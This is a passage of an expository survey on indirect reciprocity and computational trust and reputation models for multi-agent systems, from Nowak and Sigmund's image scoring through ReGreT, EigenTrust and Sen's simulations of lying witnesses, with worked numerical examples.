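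A discriminator pays c and receives b, so it gains b − c. The defector pays nothing, and after its first refusal it has a bad reputation. A donor that knows this, which happens with probability q, refuses to help. A donor that does not know it helps, so the defector gains (1 − q)b on average. The discriminator does better if

b − c > (1 − q)b.

Expanding the right-hand side gives b − c > b − qb. Cancelling b leaves qb > c, or

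q > c/b.

When a donation gives the recipient 3 and takes 1 from the donor, discriminators do better than defectors only if donors know the reputations of more than a third of the agents they meet. If they know half, a discriminator gains 2 and a defector gains 1.5. If they know a quarter, the defector gains 2.25, which is more than the discriminator gains.

Knowing enough reputations is necessary for stable cooperation but not sufficient. A defector has a good reputation until its first turn as donor, so the population must stay together long enough for the defector's bad reputation to harm it. The average number of rounds must exceed (qb + c)/(qb − c), with every agent acting as either donor or recipient in each round. In this example, the threshold is 5 rounds when q is one half and 2 when donors know everyone. Discriminators must also be common enough at the start, or defectors win.

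Agents that help everyone undermine cooperation based on reputation. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, each agent had a threshold for how good another agent's reputation must be before it would help. When offspring occasionally took up a random threshold, cooperation rose and collapsed in endless cycles. Discriminators, which helped only agents with good reputations, displaced defectors. Without defectors, agents that helped everyone did just as well as discriminators, so they sometimes multiplied by chance. Once there were enough of them, defectors returned and exploited them. Cooperation lasted much longer in runs without unconditional cooperators.

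Under their equations, defectors can invade once the share of discriminators falls below c(2 − w)/(bwq), where b is the benefit of being helped, c is the cost of helping, w is the chance of another round and q is the chance of knowing another agent's reputation. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1, ten rounds on average (w = 0.9) and every reputation known (q = 1), that share is about 41%. Defectors can then invade a population in which six agents in ten help everyone, even though every reputation is public and correct. Nowak's cooperators protected each other by clustering on a grid, but in a mixed population unconditional cooperators depend on others to punish defectors, and that punishment weakens as unconditional cooperators become more common.

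Group size also matters because it affects how much information each agent has about the others. In another set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen agents observed each interaction, and the rest received no information about it. Over time, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, even though Nowak and Sigmund gave the larger groups proportionally more interactions.

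### Refusing a defector without losing a good name

Nowak and Sigmund themselves pointed out a flaw in image scoring. An agent loses a point for refusing to help a known defector, just as it would for refusing a generous neighbour. If help gives the recipient 3 and takes 1 from the donor, an agent that refuses saves 1 but may lose 3 when the next donor sees its lower score. To keep its score high, an agent would do better to help everyone, which lets defectors invade.

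Because of this flaw, one mistake can lead to a series of refusals. If a discriminator tries to help and fails, its score drops. Another discriminator may then refuse to help it and lose a point, and a third may refuse the second. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later theoretical work in which image scoring could not keep cooperation stable once agents made such errors.

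The solution is to judge an act partly by its recipient. Researchers call a rule for assigning reputations a social norm. Image scoring is a first-order norm because it depends only on the act. Second-order norms also depend on the recipient's reputation, and third-order norms add the donor's own. The table compares image scoring with two second-order norms.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
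|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Both alternatives let an agent refuse to help a defector and keep its good reputation. Stern judging also penalises an agent for helping a defector, so helping unconditionally ruins its reputation.

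Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for every norm of this kind that could sustain cooperation. If reputations are either good or bad, a third-order norm assigns one in each of eight situations, so there are 256 possible norms. An agent must also decide whether to help in four situations, depending on its own reputation and the recipient's, so there are 16 possible rules for acting. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight keep cooperation stable against defectors despite occasional errors. These are known as the "leading eight", and they include simple standing and stern judging. Under all eight, a donor gets a good reputation for helping a good recipient and a bad one for refusing, while a good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) later derived all the stable norms for public reputations, including the leading eight, while allowing for several types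 of error, in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*.

Public reputations are a strong assumption, however. As *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains, Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model in effect has a central authority that watches everyone and assigns their reputations. If agents form their own opinions from what they see, they can disagree, and the disagreements spread even when every agent follows the norm. Suppose A helps B, but C misreads this as a refusal and marks A as bad. C later refuses to help A, as stern judging requires. D saw A help B and still thinks A is good, so D marks C as bad for refusing A. D then refuses to help C, and everyone who still thinks C is good marks D as bad.

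Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, measured the damage in simulations of 50 agents, where the benefit of helping was five times the cost. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an interaction and misread what it saw 5% of the time. Agents tended to copy more successful agents and occasionally tried a random strategy. Each of the leading eight strategies competed separately with agents that always helped and agents that never did.

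Stern judging, one of the most successful norms when reputations are public, almost disappeared, and the population defected almost all the time. With private opinions, agents following stern judging ended up assigning reputations more or less at random. Simple standing and two other norms lasted less than 1% of the time. Simple standing fails because it restores a defector's good name whenever the defector refuses to cooperate with another agent with a bad reputation, which happens often in a population full of defectors. Its followers regarded 31% of unconditional defectors as good.

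The exception was a norm called consistent standing, which agents followed 89% of the time. It resembles stern judging, except that when two agents with bad reputations meet, the donor should help, which gives both a way back to cooperation. But average cooperation under consistent standing rarely exceeded 65% when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefits, error rates and chances of observation.

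Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, found that scoring reputations on a scale can keep cooperation stable where good-or-bad labels fail. On a scale, a single misread act need not give a good agent a bad reputation. A designer could also replace private opinions with one published score for each agent, so that everyone has the same view of who is good. That score is only as reliable as the reports it is based on, and none of these models includes witnesses that lie.

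### Leaving a bad neighbour

Unlike agents on Nowak's grid, which are fixed in place, software agents can usually move away from a defector, because a link is only an entry in a list of partners. In 2010 Nathan Griffiths and Michael Luck designed agents that assess their neighbourhood and rewire their links away from cheats.

An agent can gain more by leaving neighbours that cheat than by refusing to help them. For example, suppose an agent has eight neighbours, of which five return its help and three never do. Each act of help takes 1 point from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient. If the agent helps all eight, it loses 8 points and receives 15, a net gain of 7 per round. If it stops helping the three cheats, it gains 10. If it instead replaces them with three newcomers, one of which also cheats, and helps all eight neighbours, it receives 21 points from the seven that return its help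 and gains 13.

Rewiring also hurts the cheat more than one refusal would, because the cheat loses every future chance to exploit that neighbour. But rewiring works only if better partners are available. A cheat that can easily find new neighbours, or come back under a new name, loses little by being dropped.

### Checking a partner less often

Conditional trust takes ongoing effort, because an agent must find out what its partner did and remember it. Most models of repeated games leave this effort out. Han, Perret and Powers (2020) included it in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* and asked whether an agent could reduce it by checking a proven partner less often.

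The usual benchmark is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last move. It has to check that move every round, which lowers its payoff by an amount Han and colleagues call ε. They added a strategy that starts as tit-for-tat and counts the partner's cooperative moves minus its defections. Once the count reaches a threshold, the agent cooperates every round and checks the partner's move only with probability p. If it catches the partner defecting, it goes back to tit-for-tat.

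In the standard case, each agent gains 1 point per round when both cooperate, an exploited cooperator loses 1 and a successful defector gains 2. A pair plays 50 rounds on average, the threshold is 3, p is 1/4 and each check deducts 0.25 points. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, tit-for-tat loses 12.5 points to checking and keeps 37.5, while the trusting strategy loses about 3.7 and keeps 46.3.

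The obvious way to exploit a truster is to cooperate until its checks become rare. Han and colleagues therefore included a strategy that cooperates just long enough to win trust and then always defects. Against a truster that checks one round in four, it gets away with about four defections. Leaving out the cost of checking, it earns about 11 over 50 rounds, compared with 50 for cooperating throughout. If the truster checks only one round in 50, the exploiter gets away with about 31 defections and earns about 64. With these payoffs, betrayal becomes worthwhile when the truster checks less than about once in 29 rounds.

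Han and colleagues then let these two strategies compete with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection in a population of 100 agents that tended to imitate more successful agents. When checking was free, the trusting strategy and tit-for-tat were both common. As the cost rose, tit-for-tat quickly became rare. The trusting strategy remained the most common up to a cost of about 0.3 per check, above which unconditional defection took over.

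The trusting strategy did best when the stakes were moderate. When they were very low, the effort of checking outweighed the gains from cooperation, and agents mostly defected. When they were very high and partners met for only about 20 rounds, a single betrayal after trust was established gained so much that exploiters dominated. Longer relationships allowed trust to survive at higher stakes. In one case, the option of trusting reduced cooperation overall, because checking took little effort but trusters rarely did it, which let in exploiters that tit-for-tat would have kept out.

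The model puts trusting agents at a disadvantage by assuming that the exploiter knows exactly when checks become rare. It also helps them by assuming that a check always reveals the truth, whereas an agent that buys data from a supplier may pay for an inspection and still miss the fault. For agents that can check reliably, the result supports a compromise in which they start cautiously, relax once a partner has proved itself, and keep making unpredictable checks often enough to make betrayal unprofitable.

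### Agents that learn whom to call good

In all these reputation models the researcher writes the norm, whereas Ren and colleagues had agents learn for themselves which neighbours deserved a good reputation. Each agent has two neural networks. It uses one to decide whether to cooperate, based on its own reputation and those of its neighbours, and the other to rate each neighbour from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives.

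The method, called LR2, also uses reputation to change what each agent tries to maximise:

reward = β × game payoff + (1 − β) × reputation × game payoff,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the payoff an agent keeps regardless of its reputation. The rating network learns to give ratings that lead neighbours to behave in ways that benefit the agent doing the rating. The table shows how often agents cooperated after training in two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 1.

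| | Defector gains 1.1, victim loses 0.1 | Defector gains 1.3, victim loses 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see only neighbours' past moves | 0% | 0% |
| Agents see reputations | 95% | 0% |
| Reputation also changes the reward (LR2) | 100% | 98% |

Under LR2, cooperators formed clusters like those on Nowak's grid, and these clusters grew once agents had learned to rate defectors low. Agents did best when training gave them a mild incentive to agree with others' ratings. At one of the stronger temptations to defect, making agreement as important as reward produced the least cooperation.

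The second row of the table matters most for open systems. In the harder game, agents cooperated only when reputation changed their reward; seeing reputations was not enough. With β at 0.5, a defector with a reputation of 0 that gets 1.3 from a victim receives a reward of only 0.65. A cooperator with a perfect reputation receives the full 1 for mutual cooperation, so the defector no longer does better. The agents learned whom to rate badly, but their designers had built the ratings into their rewards, which the owner of a self-interested agent has no reason to do.

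Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found another problem with this reward. A cooperator that loses 0.3 to a defector receives −0.3 if its reputation is perfect but only −0.15 if it is 0, so the cooperators with the best reputations are penalised most for being exploited. Their own method, COOPER, uses the game's reward unchanged, and each agent learns how to rate others and how to act on the ratings purely from what it earns in the game.

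The tests used ten agents. In one experiment, a single COOPER agent played among defectors that would cooperate only with partners of high reputation. It learned to keep cooperating until it had earned that reputation, and when it occupied a well-connected position, its good ratings of others spread and led the defectors to cooperate among themselves. In another, two of the COOPER agent's nine companions cooperated unconditionally. Although nobody had programmed it to look for agents that never retaliate, it exploited these two a little by cooperating with them slightly less than with the others. It didn't defect against them completely because the other agents would have found out.

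When all ten agents used COOPER, they learned to cooperate from scratch, although the improvement was moderate in a more complicated game where agents collect coins on a grid. They sometimes developed strange norms. In a fully connected network, agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had just defected against. This norm is very different from the leading eight, and agents that follow it might do badly with partners trained elsewhere.

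Song and colleagues also removed each source of evidence in turn. Without gossip from neighbours, cooperation fell considerably. Without direct experience, it never emerged, because the ratings had no connection to what anyone had done. Gossip is useful here partly because all the agents report their opinions honestly. Training penalises an agent for straying from the unweighted average of its neighbours' opinions. The agent's willingness to cooperate depends on its partner's record, but this penalty pushes it to trust all its informants equally, whatever their record.

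## The first models for computing trust and reputation (1994 to 2003)

An agent that remembers how its neighbours behaved still needs a way to use that memory to make decisions. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) proposed one of the earliest sets of formulas for this.

Marsh distinguished three quantities. Basic trust is how trusting an agent is in general, based on all its past experience. General trust is how far it trusts one particular agent, and situational trust is how far it trusts that agent with one particular job. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but not to fly the plane.

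On Marsh's scale, which runs from −1 to just below 1, a value of 0 may mean only that two agents have never met, whereas a negative value means distrust, which normally needs some evidence. Situational trust is

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust.

Utility, between −1 and 1, is what the agent stands to gain from the job. Importance, between 0 and 1, is how much the job currently matters to it. The agent estimates general trust from the values it remembers from similar jobs with the same partner. An optimist takes the highest value, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the mean. Because memory is limited, an optimist's trust can drop suddenly when its best experience with a partner becomes too old to remember, even if the partner has done nothing wrong.

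The agent cooperates if situational trust is above a threshold:

threshold = importance × risk / (competence + general trust).

Marsh illustrates this with two agents that each have to move a piece of furniture too heavy for one. The first agent puts the utility of getting help at 0.8, the importance at 0.5 and its general trust in the second at 0.63, so its situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.252. It puts the risk of damage at 0.4 and the second agent's competence at 0.7, so its threshold for cooperating is 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.7 + 0.63), or about 0.15. The first agent cooperates because its situational trust is above this threshold.

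In a second case, general trust is only 0.25, importance is 0.85, risk is 0.3 and competence is 0.8. Situational trust is 0.17 and the threshold about 0.24, so the agent refuses. Marsh puts the higher threshold down to the greater importance of the job. But importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out, and the agent cooperates whenever

utility × general trust > risk / (competence + general trust).

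In the second case the left side is 0.2 and the right side about 0.29, so the agent would refuse however important the job was. Its decision changed mainly because its trust was lower. Marsh also suggested a threshold for urgent jobs that divides by importance instead of multiplying by it, so that importance does affect the decision.

Negative values cause worse problems. If an agent completely distrusts its partner and expects the worst possible outcome, the two minus signs cancel and situational trust is positive. The threshold can also become negative when distrust outweighs competence. With a general trust of −0.5, a competence of 0.2, a risk of 0.5 and full importance, the threshold is about −1.7. If utility is 0.8, situational trust is −0.4, which is above the threshold, so the agent cooperates with a partner it considers untrustworthy and incompetent. Marsh listed many of these problems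 himself and thought that later versions might drop trust from the threshold.

Trust in this model is conditional, because the agent raises or lowers its general trust after each dealing. It lowers its trust more if the partner refuses to help after receiving help earlier. When an agent is ordered to finish a job with a partner it does not trust, Marsh suggests safeguards. For example, agents moving furniture can move each piece a little way in turn so that neither gets far ahead.

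Marsh's agents rely on their own dealings and do not ask witnesses, so they rarely have to judge whether a report is honest. Marsh considered letting an agent take into account how much its partner trusts it, but noted that the partner might not give a true answer if asked. The closest thing to a witness's report in his model is a professional qualification, which an agent may accept as evidence of competence.

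### Trust as a set of beliefs

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone thought that a number alone left out what an agent most needs to know. For them, one agent trusts another with a task when it has a goal and believes that the other is able and willing to do the task, and that doing it would achieve the goal. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), they argue that these beliefs affect what the trusting agent does next, so an estimate of the chance of success cannot replace them.

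Suppose two freight agents each deliver on time 60% of the time. One plans poor routes, while the other plans well but puts better-paying customers first. A customer could help the first by sending it a route, and could give the second a reason to hurry by adding a penalty for lateness, but neither remedy would work on the other agent. A customer that knew only the on-time rate could not tell which remedy to try.

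Castelfranchi and Falcone's main opponent was the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that talk of trust in business adds nothing to a calculation of risk. They concede that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a young man from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the young man's character and upbringing, not the probability of an assault, and has no interest in the colour of the young man's car. A theory that starts from the probability does not explain why only some facts should change it.

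They also object to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the model for all trust. Two agents with a common goal may have no temptation to cheat each other, but each still relies on the other to do its part properly.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), had already calculated a "degree of trust" from the underlying beliefs and used it to decide whether to delegate. They accept using a number to make the decision, but object to keeping the number and discarding the reasons for it. Hübner, Lorini and colleagues, in *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, built this approach into a working software agent.

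These beliefs are hard to form in an open system, where an agent can often see that a delivery was late but rarely knows whether the supplier planned badly or took a better offer. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow the truster to draw on observation, reasoning, stereotypes and what others say. They treat trust in a source of information as something to model separately, so an agent should not assume a report is honest just because it received it.

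### Counting good and bad outcomes

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes a system that needs much less information. For each agent, it uses only the number of good outcomes, r, and the number of bad ones, s, to estimate the chance that the next outcome will be good.

Let p be that unknown chance. Before seeing any evidence, we can treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If outcomes are independent, the probability of seeing r good outcomes and s bad ones in a particular order is p^r × (1 − p)^s. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of p given this record is proportional to the same expression. So p has a beta distribution, after which the system is named.

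The expected value of p is its average, weighted by these likelihoods:

E(p) = [integral of p^(r+1) × (1 − p)^s] / [integral of p^r × (1 − p)^s],

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For whole numbers a and b, the integral of p^a × (1 − p)^b over that range is a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!, so

E(p) = [(r + 1)! × s! / (r + s + 2)!] × [(r + s + 1)! / (r! × s!)] = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

An agent with 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones therefore scores 9/12, or 0.75, whereas the simple proportion of good outcomes would be 0.8. The formula in effect starts every agent with one good and one bad outcome, which matters most when there is little evidence. A newcomer scores 0.5, and one good outcome raises this only to 0.67. With 800 good outcomes and 200 bad ones, the score is almost exactly 0.8.

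In the version that Jøsang and Ismail describe, both parties to a deal send feedback to a central office, which publishes everyone's ratings. Feedback can be mixed, so a parcel that arrives intact but late might count as half a good outcome and half a bad one. The office can also give more weight to expensive deals, which makes it harder to build a good reputation through low-value sales. It combines reports from several sources by adding up their good and bad outcomes, which works only if the reports are independent.

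#### Forgetting old outcomes

An agent may change, so the system can give old evidence less weight. Each time new feedback arrives, it multiplies both old totals by a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1:

new r = λ × old r + latest good feedback,

and likewise for s. If λ is 1, the system keeps everything. If λ is 0, only the latest feedback counts.

Jøsang and Ismail test this on an agent that behaves well 25 times and then badly 25 times. With λ at 1, its score after the 50 dealings is 0.5, so a customer could not tell from the score that the agent had behaved badly in all of its last 25 dealings. With λ at 0.9, the score falls below 0.5 after seven bad outcomes and ends at about 0.14.

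Forgetting also limits how high an agent's score can rise. With λ at 0.9, the total for an agent that has always behaved well stays below or at 10, so its score can never exceed 11/12, or about 0.92. A cheat's bad outcomes fade just as quickly. When λ is 0, one good deal gives any agent a score of 0.67, whatever it did before. The best setting depends on how fast agents change, which a designer may not know in advance.

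#### Discounting what others report

Feedback from an agent with a poor reputation should count for less. To arrange this, Jøsang and Ismail divide an agent's record into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Suppose a witness with 8 good outcomes and no bad ones reports that a seller has 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones. Belief in the witness is 8/10, or 0.8. The report translates to a belief in the seller of 0.667 and a disbelief of 0.167. The system multiplies both by 0.8, which gives 0.533 and 0.133, and treats the remaining 0.333 as uncertainty.

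It converts the result back into outcomes by doubling each figure and dividing by the uncertainty. This gives 3.2 good outcomes and 0.8 bad ones, so the ten reported outcomes count as four, and the seller's score from this report alone is 0.7 instead of 0.75. If the witness's own record were 8 good and 8 bad outcomes, the ten would count as only about 1.2. A report from a witness with no record does not change the seller's score.

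The discount is weak because it depends on how the witness has behaved as a trading partner. A seller that always ships on time but lies about its competitors keeps a high reputation, so its lies carry almost full weight. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. The system also relies on a separate means of authentication to deal with agents that change identity.

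### Judging an agent by its associates

Sabater i Mir (2003), in *Trust and reputation for agent societies*, criticises an earlier system, Histos, for the same mistake of assuming that a good seller is a reliable witness. He also sorts models by the dishonesty they allow for. Some have no defence against lies except a large number of honest raters, and others have specific methods for dealing with liars. In a middle group, witnesses may hide information but never invent it. In one of these models, a witness may keep quiet about another agent's good conduct but does not make up bad conduct, because the agent asking might have watched the same game.

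ReGreT, the system that Sabater i Mir developed with Carles Sierra and first published in 2001, evaluates witnesses separately from sellers. It also tries to estimate the reputation of agents that nobody has reported on, using four kinds of evidence.

The model starts with direct trust, which an agent calculates from its own dealings. The agent can keep separate values for different aspects of a seller's conduct, such as quality and delivery time, and combine them into an overall value. Each value comes with a measure of its reliability, so the agent can distinguish a rating based on two deals from one based on fifty.

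Witness reputation comes from other agents' reports. ReGreT weights each report by the witness's credibility, which depends partly on whether the witness's earlier reports matched the agent's own experience. A new witness has no such record, so the agent looks at the witness's social relations instead. A witness that competes with the seller has a reason to criticize it, and one that cooperates with the seller has a reason to praise it.

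If there are too few credible witnesses, the agent can use neighbourhood reputation, where the neighbourhood is that of the agent it is judging. Suppose a buyer knows nothing about timber mill B, but has bought from mill N and always received good wood. If the buyer also knows that B and N work closely together, ReGreT can apply a rule of this form:

if N offers good quality and B cooperates with N, then expect good quality from B.

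The strength of the conclusion depends on how much the buyer trusts N and how close the two mills are. The designer has to write rules that suit the market. For example, two mills that cooperate might well share quality standards, but their cooperation is weak evidence that they charge the same prices.

System reputation needs even less knowledge of the individual, because it is a default value based on the agent's role or institution. A buyer that expects good service from a company can start by expecting the same from any of the company's sales agents.

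These substitutes matter less as experience builds up. ReGreT weights direct trust by its reliability and gives the remaining weight to reputation. Suppose a buyer's few dealings with a seller give a direct trust of 0.2, with a reliability of 0.25, while the seller's reputation is 0.8. The buyer's overall trust is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65. If further dealings go just as badly and reliability rises to 0.9, overall trust falls to 0.26, even with the same reputation.

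Judging an agent by its associates is reasonable where they share an owner, a workshop or a set of rules. Elsewhere it can penalise an honest agent for a partner's conduct or reward a cheat for working with a respectable firm. The method also needs information about who cooperates and competes with whom. Sabater i Mir accepts that this information exists only where agents interact in many ways, so the method is least likely to help with a newcomer that has no known connections.

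ReGreT relies on the map being accurate, though it does not assume that any witness is honest. A seller that secretly owned a supposedly independent witness could get false praise past the social check, at least until the buyer had compared enough of that witness's reports with its own experience.

### Scores weighted by the raters' own scores

In the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, users' programs downloaded music and other files directly from one another. Malicious agents answered almost every request with a fake or broken file, and no central office collected complaints. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a way for the agents to jointly calculate one reputation score for each member of the network.

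Each agent i first subtracts the number of bad files it has received from agent j from the number of good ones. The result is s(i, j). It then replaces any negative result with zero and divides by its total:

c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) / [sum over k of max(s(i, k), 0)].

The local scores each agent gives add up to 1, which stops an agent from boosting a friend with an enormous score. But a stranger and a proven cheat both get zero. The scores are also relative, so two agents with equal scores could both be excellent or both mediocre.

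Agent i can learn more by asking the agents it has scored for their own local scores, and weighting each answer by its score for the agent that gave it. It can then ask those agents' contacts, and so on. In a suitably connected network, every agent that continues this process reaches the same list of global scores. To calculate the list, the algorithm gives everyone an equal score and repeats the step

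new t(k) = sum over j of t(j) × c(j, k),

where t(k) is the global score of agent k. An agent scores well if agents that themselves score well have had good files from it.

In a network of three agents, A has received six more good files than bad from B, and two more good than bad from C. B has received four more good files than bad from A, but mostly bad ones from C. C has received one good file from each of the others. Their local scores are as follows.

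| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given by A | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Given by B | 1 | – | 0 |
| Given by C | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

All three start with a global score of 1/3. The first step gives

- A: 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.500
- B: 1/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.417
- C: 1/3 × 0.25 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.083

and the second gives

- A: 0.417 × 1 + 0.083 × 0.5 = 0.458
- B: 0.500 × 0.75 + 0.083 × 0.5 = 0.417
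- C: 0.500 × 0.25 + 0.417 × 0 = 0.125

A's score falls in the second step because C's good opinion of it now counts for less. With more steps, the scores settle at about 0.471, 0.412 and 0.118. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulated network of 1,000 agents, the scores settled in fewer than ten steps.

This is the same calculation that gave each agent's share of the consensus in DeGroot's model, so an agent's global score is the influence it would have if everyone averaged their views using the local scores as trust weights. Unlike DeGroot's experts, an agent that starts sending bad files gets lower local scores and so loses influence over everyone else's reputation.

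#### Agents trusted in advance

The basic calculation has a serious flaw. Suppose A and B are honest, while C and D are malicious and give all their trust to each other. B gives all its trust to A. A gives 0.9 of its trust to B and the other 0.1 to C, because C once sent it a good file. In every step, a tenth of A's score passes to C and never returns, so C and D eventually hold the entire score.

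To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues choose a few pre-trusted agents, such as the designers of the network, and give them a fixed share of the score in every step:

new t(k) = (1 − a) × [sum over j of t(j) × c(j, k)] + a × p(k),

where a is a constant between 0 and 1, and p(k) divides the fixed share among the pre-trusted agents and is zero for everyone else. If A is pre-trusted and a is 0.2, the scores settle at 0.47 for A, 0.34 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.08 for D. The malicious pair's share has fallen from everything to about 19%.

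An agent that has had no good experience with anyone also gives its trust to the pre-trusted agents. Trust in them is unconditional, because neither p nor a depends on how they behave. Kamvar and colleagues warn that the method suffers if even one pre-trusted agent belongs to a malicious group, but they leave open how best to choose these agents.

#### From scores to downloads

If every agent downloaded from the highest scorer, that agent would soon do nearly all the work, like the overloaded providers Yu described. Agents therefore choose at random, favouring those with higher scores. With a 10% probability, they pick an agent with a score of zero, since otherwise a newcomer might never earn a reputation.

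An agent that calculated its own score could lie about it, so in EigenTrust several other agents calculate it. The network assigns them in a way that the scored agent cannot control. If they disagree, the majority decides.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated 63 good agents, three of them pre-trusted, and added different numbers of malicious ones. When malicious agents made up 40% of the network and worked as a group, about 87% of downloads were fake if agents chose their sources at random. With EigenTrust, this fell to around 10%. Even with no malicious agents, 5% of downloads were bad, because honest users sometimes share broken or mislabelled files. The group did no better than malicious agents working separately, although Kamvar and colleagues note that it would have gained a great deal of trust without the pre-trusted agents.

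In the reported simulations, the method remains effective when as many as 70% of agents are malicious, but the simulations assume that the network calculates the scores correctly. A group with more than about 40% of the agents, or one operator with that many accounts, could sway the majority votes.

Malicious groups did more damage when they sometimes sent genuine files. In a network with 53 good agents and 20 malicious ones, the worst result came when the malicious agents sent genuine files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. Attackers who do this have to supply files that they would rather keep off the network, but that drawback is small if one bad file does enough harm. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not stop an agent that sends a virus once in every hundred downloads.

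EigenTrust treats an agent's ratings as honest to the extent that others trust the files it provides. Kamvar and colleagues reason that agents that are honest about their files are likely to be honest in their ratings. Castelfranchi and a co-author have argued that trust does not pass from one agent to the next as simply as such models assume, and that whether it passes depends on what each agent trusts the other to do.

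In one simulated attack, some malicious agents acted as spies. They sent only genuine files, so their own uploads could not expose them, but they gave dishonest ratings, placing all their trust in partners that sent only fakes. For every 500 genuine files the spies supplied, other agents downloaded about 5,000 fakes from the group, roughly twice as many as when each malicious agent sent a mix of genuine and fake files.

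## Giving up the assumption that neighbours report honestly (2002 to 2006)

An agent that judges its neighbours by their conduct can still be misled by what they say about others. In *Believing others*, Sen (2002) measured how much damage this does among agents that trade favours.

In Sen's simulation, 100 agents each deliver 500 parcels from a central depot to places up to three units away. An agent working alone spends effort on the journey out and back, about 2,000 units over all its deliveries. When two agents are at the depot together, one can ask the other to take its parcel. If the parcel is going no further than the helper's own, the helper's extra effort is half of what the owner saves, so agents that swap favours both gain.

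Selfish agents ask for help and never give it. The others, which Sen calls reciprocative, decide by a formula:

chance of helping = 1 / (1 + exp[(cost of favour − β × average cost − balance) / τ]).

The balance is what the helper has saved through the other agent's favours, minus what it has spent helping that agent. The constant β sets how generous an agent is to strangers, and τ, usually 0.75, sets how sharply its willingness changes. Suppose deliveries cost 4 on average and a favour costs 2. With β at 0.5, an agent helps a stranger half the time, and after one unreturned favour the chance drops to about 6.5%. With β at 2, it almost always helps a stranger, and the chance falls to a half only after three unreturned favours. Sen left out agents that help everyone, because selfish agents had easily exploited them in earlier experiments.

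Generous agents find good partners faster, but each also loses a few favours to every selfish agent. Sen's remedy was for agents to share their experience. Before helping agent i, a "believing" agent asks all the others for their balances with i and uses the total in place of its own. It still decides whether to help based on i's record, but it trusts every witness unconditionally.

Selfish agents can exploit this by lying. Some lie individually, reporting a negative balance with any agent that has helped them, so the most helpful agents get the worst reports. Others collude by also reporting a balance of +10 for any agent that has not helped them, which includes all the other selfish agents.

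| Whose balances count | What selfish agents report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the helper's own (β = 0.5) | Nothing | Reciprocative agents do better until about 80% of agents are selfish |
| Only the helper's own (β = 2) | Nothing | Selfish agents do better in every mix |
| Everyone's (β = 2) | The truth | Selfish agents gain little in any mix |
| Everyone's (β = 2) | Slander of helpers | Reciprocative agents stop helping each other once about 50% of agents lie |
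| Everyone's (β = 2) | Slander of helpers and praise of each other | Liars overwhelm the rest once they exceed about 20% |
| Only those of proven helpers (β = 2) | Slander and praise, as above | Liars gain little in any mix |

Collusion does so much damage because the liars' praise for one another adds up. In a group with 60 liars, each has 59 accomplices whose praise totals 590 points. Honest agents must do that liar favours worth nearly 600 points before the total counts against it. In Sen's simulations, liars in a group of this kind cut their own work by about half. Honest agents facing colluding liars did about 75% more work than if they had ignored everyone and delivered their own parcels.

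In the last row of the table, an agent counts a witness's report only if that witness has saved the agent more than it has cost the agent. When half the agents were colluding liars, reciprocative agents finished with an average cost of about 1,630. The liars averaged 1,944, only slightly less than the cost of working alone.

This success is largely due to how Sen set up the test. Selfish agents never help anyone, so they never qualify as witnesses and their reports have no effect. Sen explicitly assumes that helpful agents are also honest, the same assumption that the spies in EigenTrust's simulations exploited. He also notes that a helpful agent might lie to put others off a good partner and keep that partner to itself. He suggests, but does not test, learning an agent's honesty separately from its helpfulness.

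Agents also need time to find out who is helpful, so selfish agents still did slightly better when agents had fewer than about 100 parcels each. Selfish agents also did better in a group of 500 agents with 500 parcels each, because each could take a little from many partners.

### Weighting witnesses by their past accuracy

An agent can learn a witness's honesty separately by comparing its own experience with the witness's past reports, as in ReGreT. Bin Yu and Munindar Singh arrived at this method after building a system that trusted every witness. In *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (2002), they set out to replace central rating sites such as eBay's with agents that find witnesses for each other.

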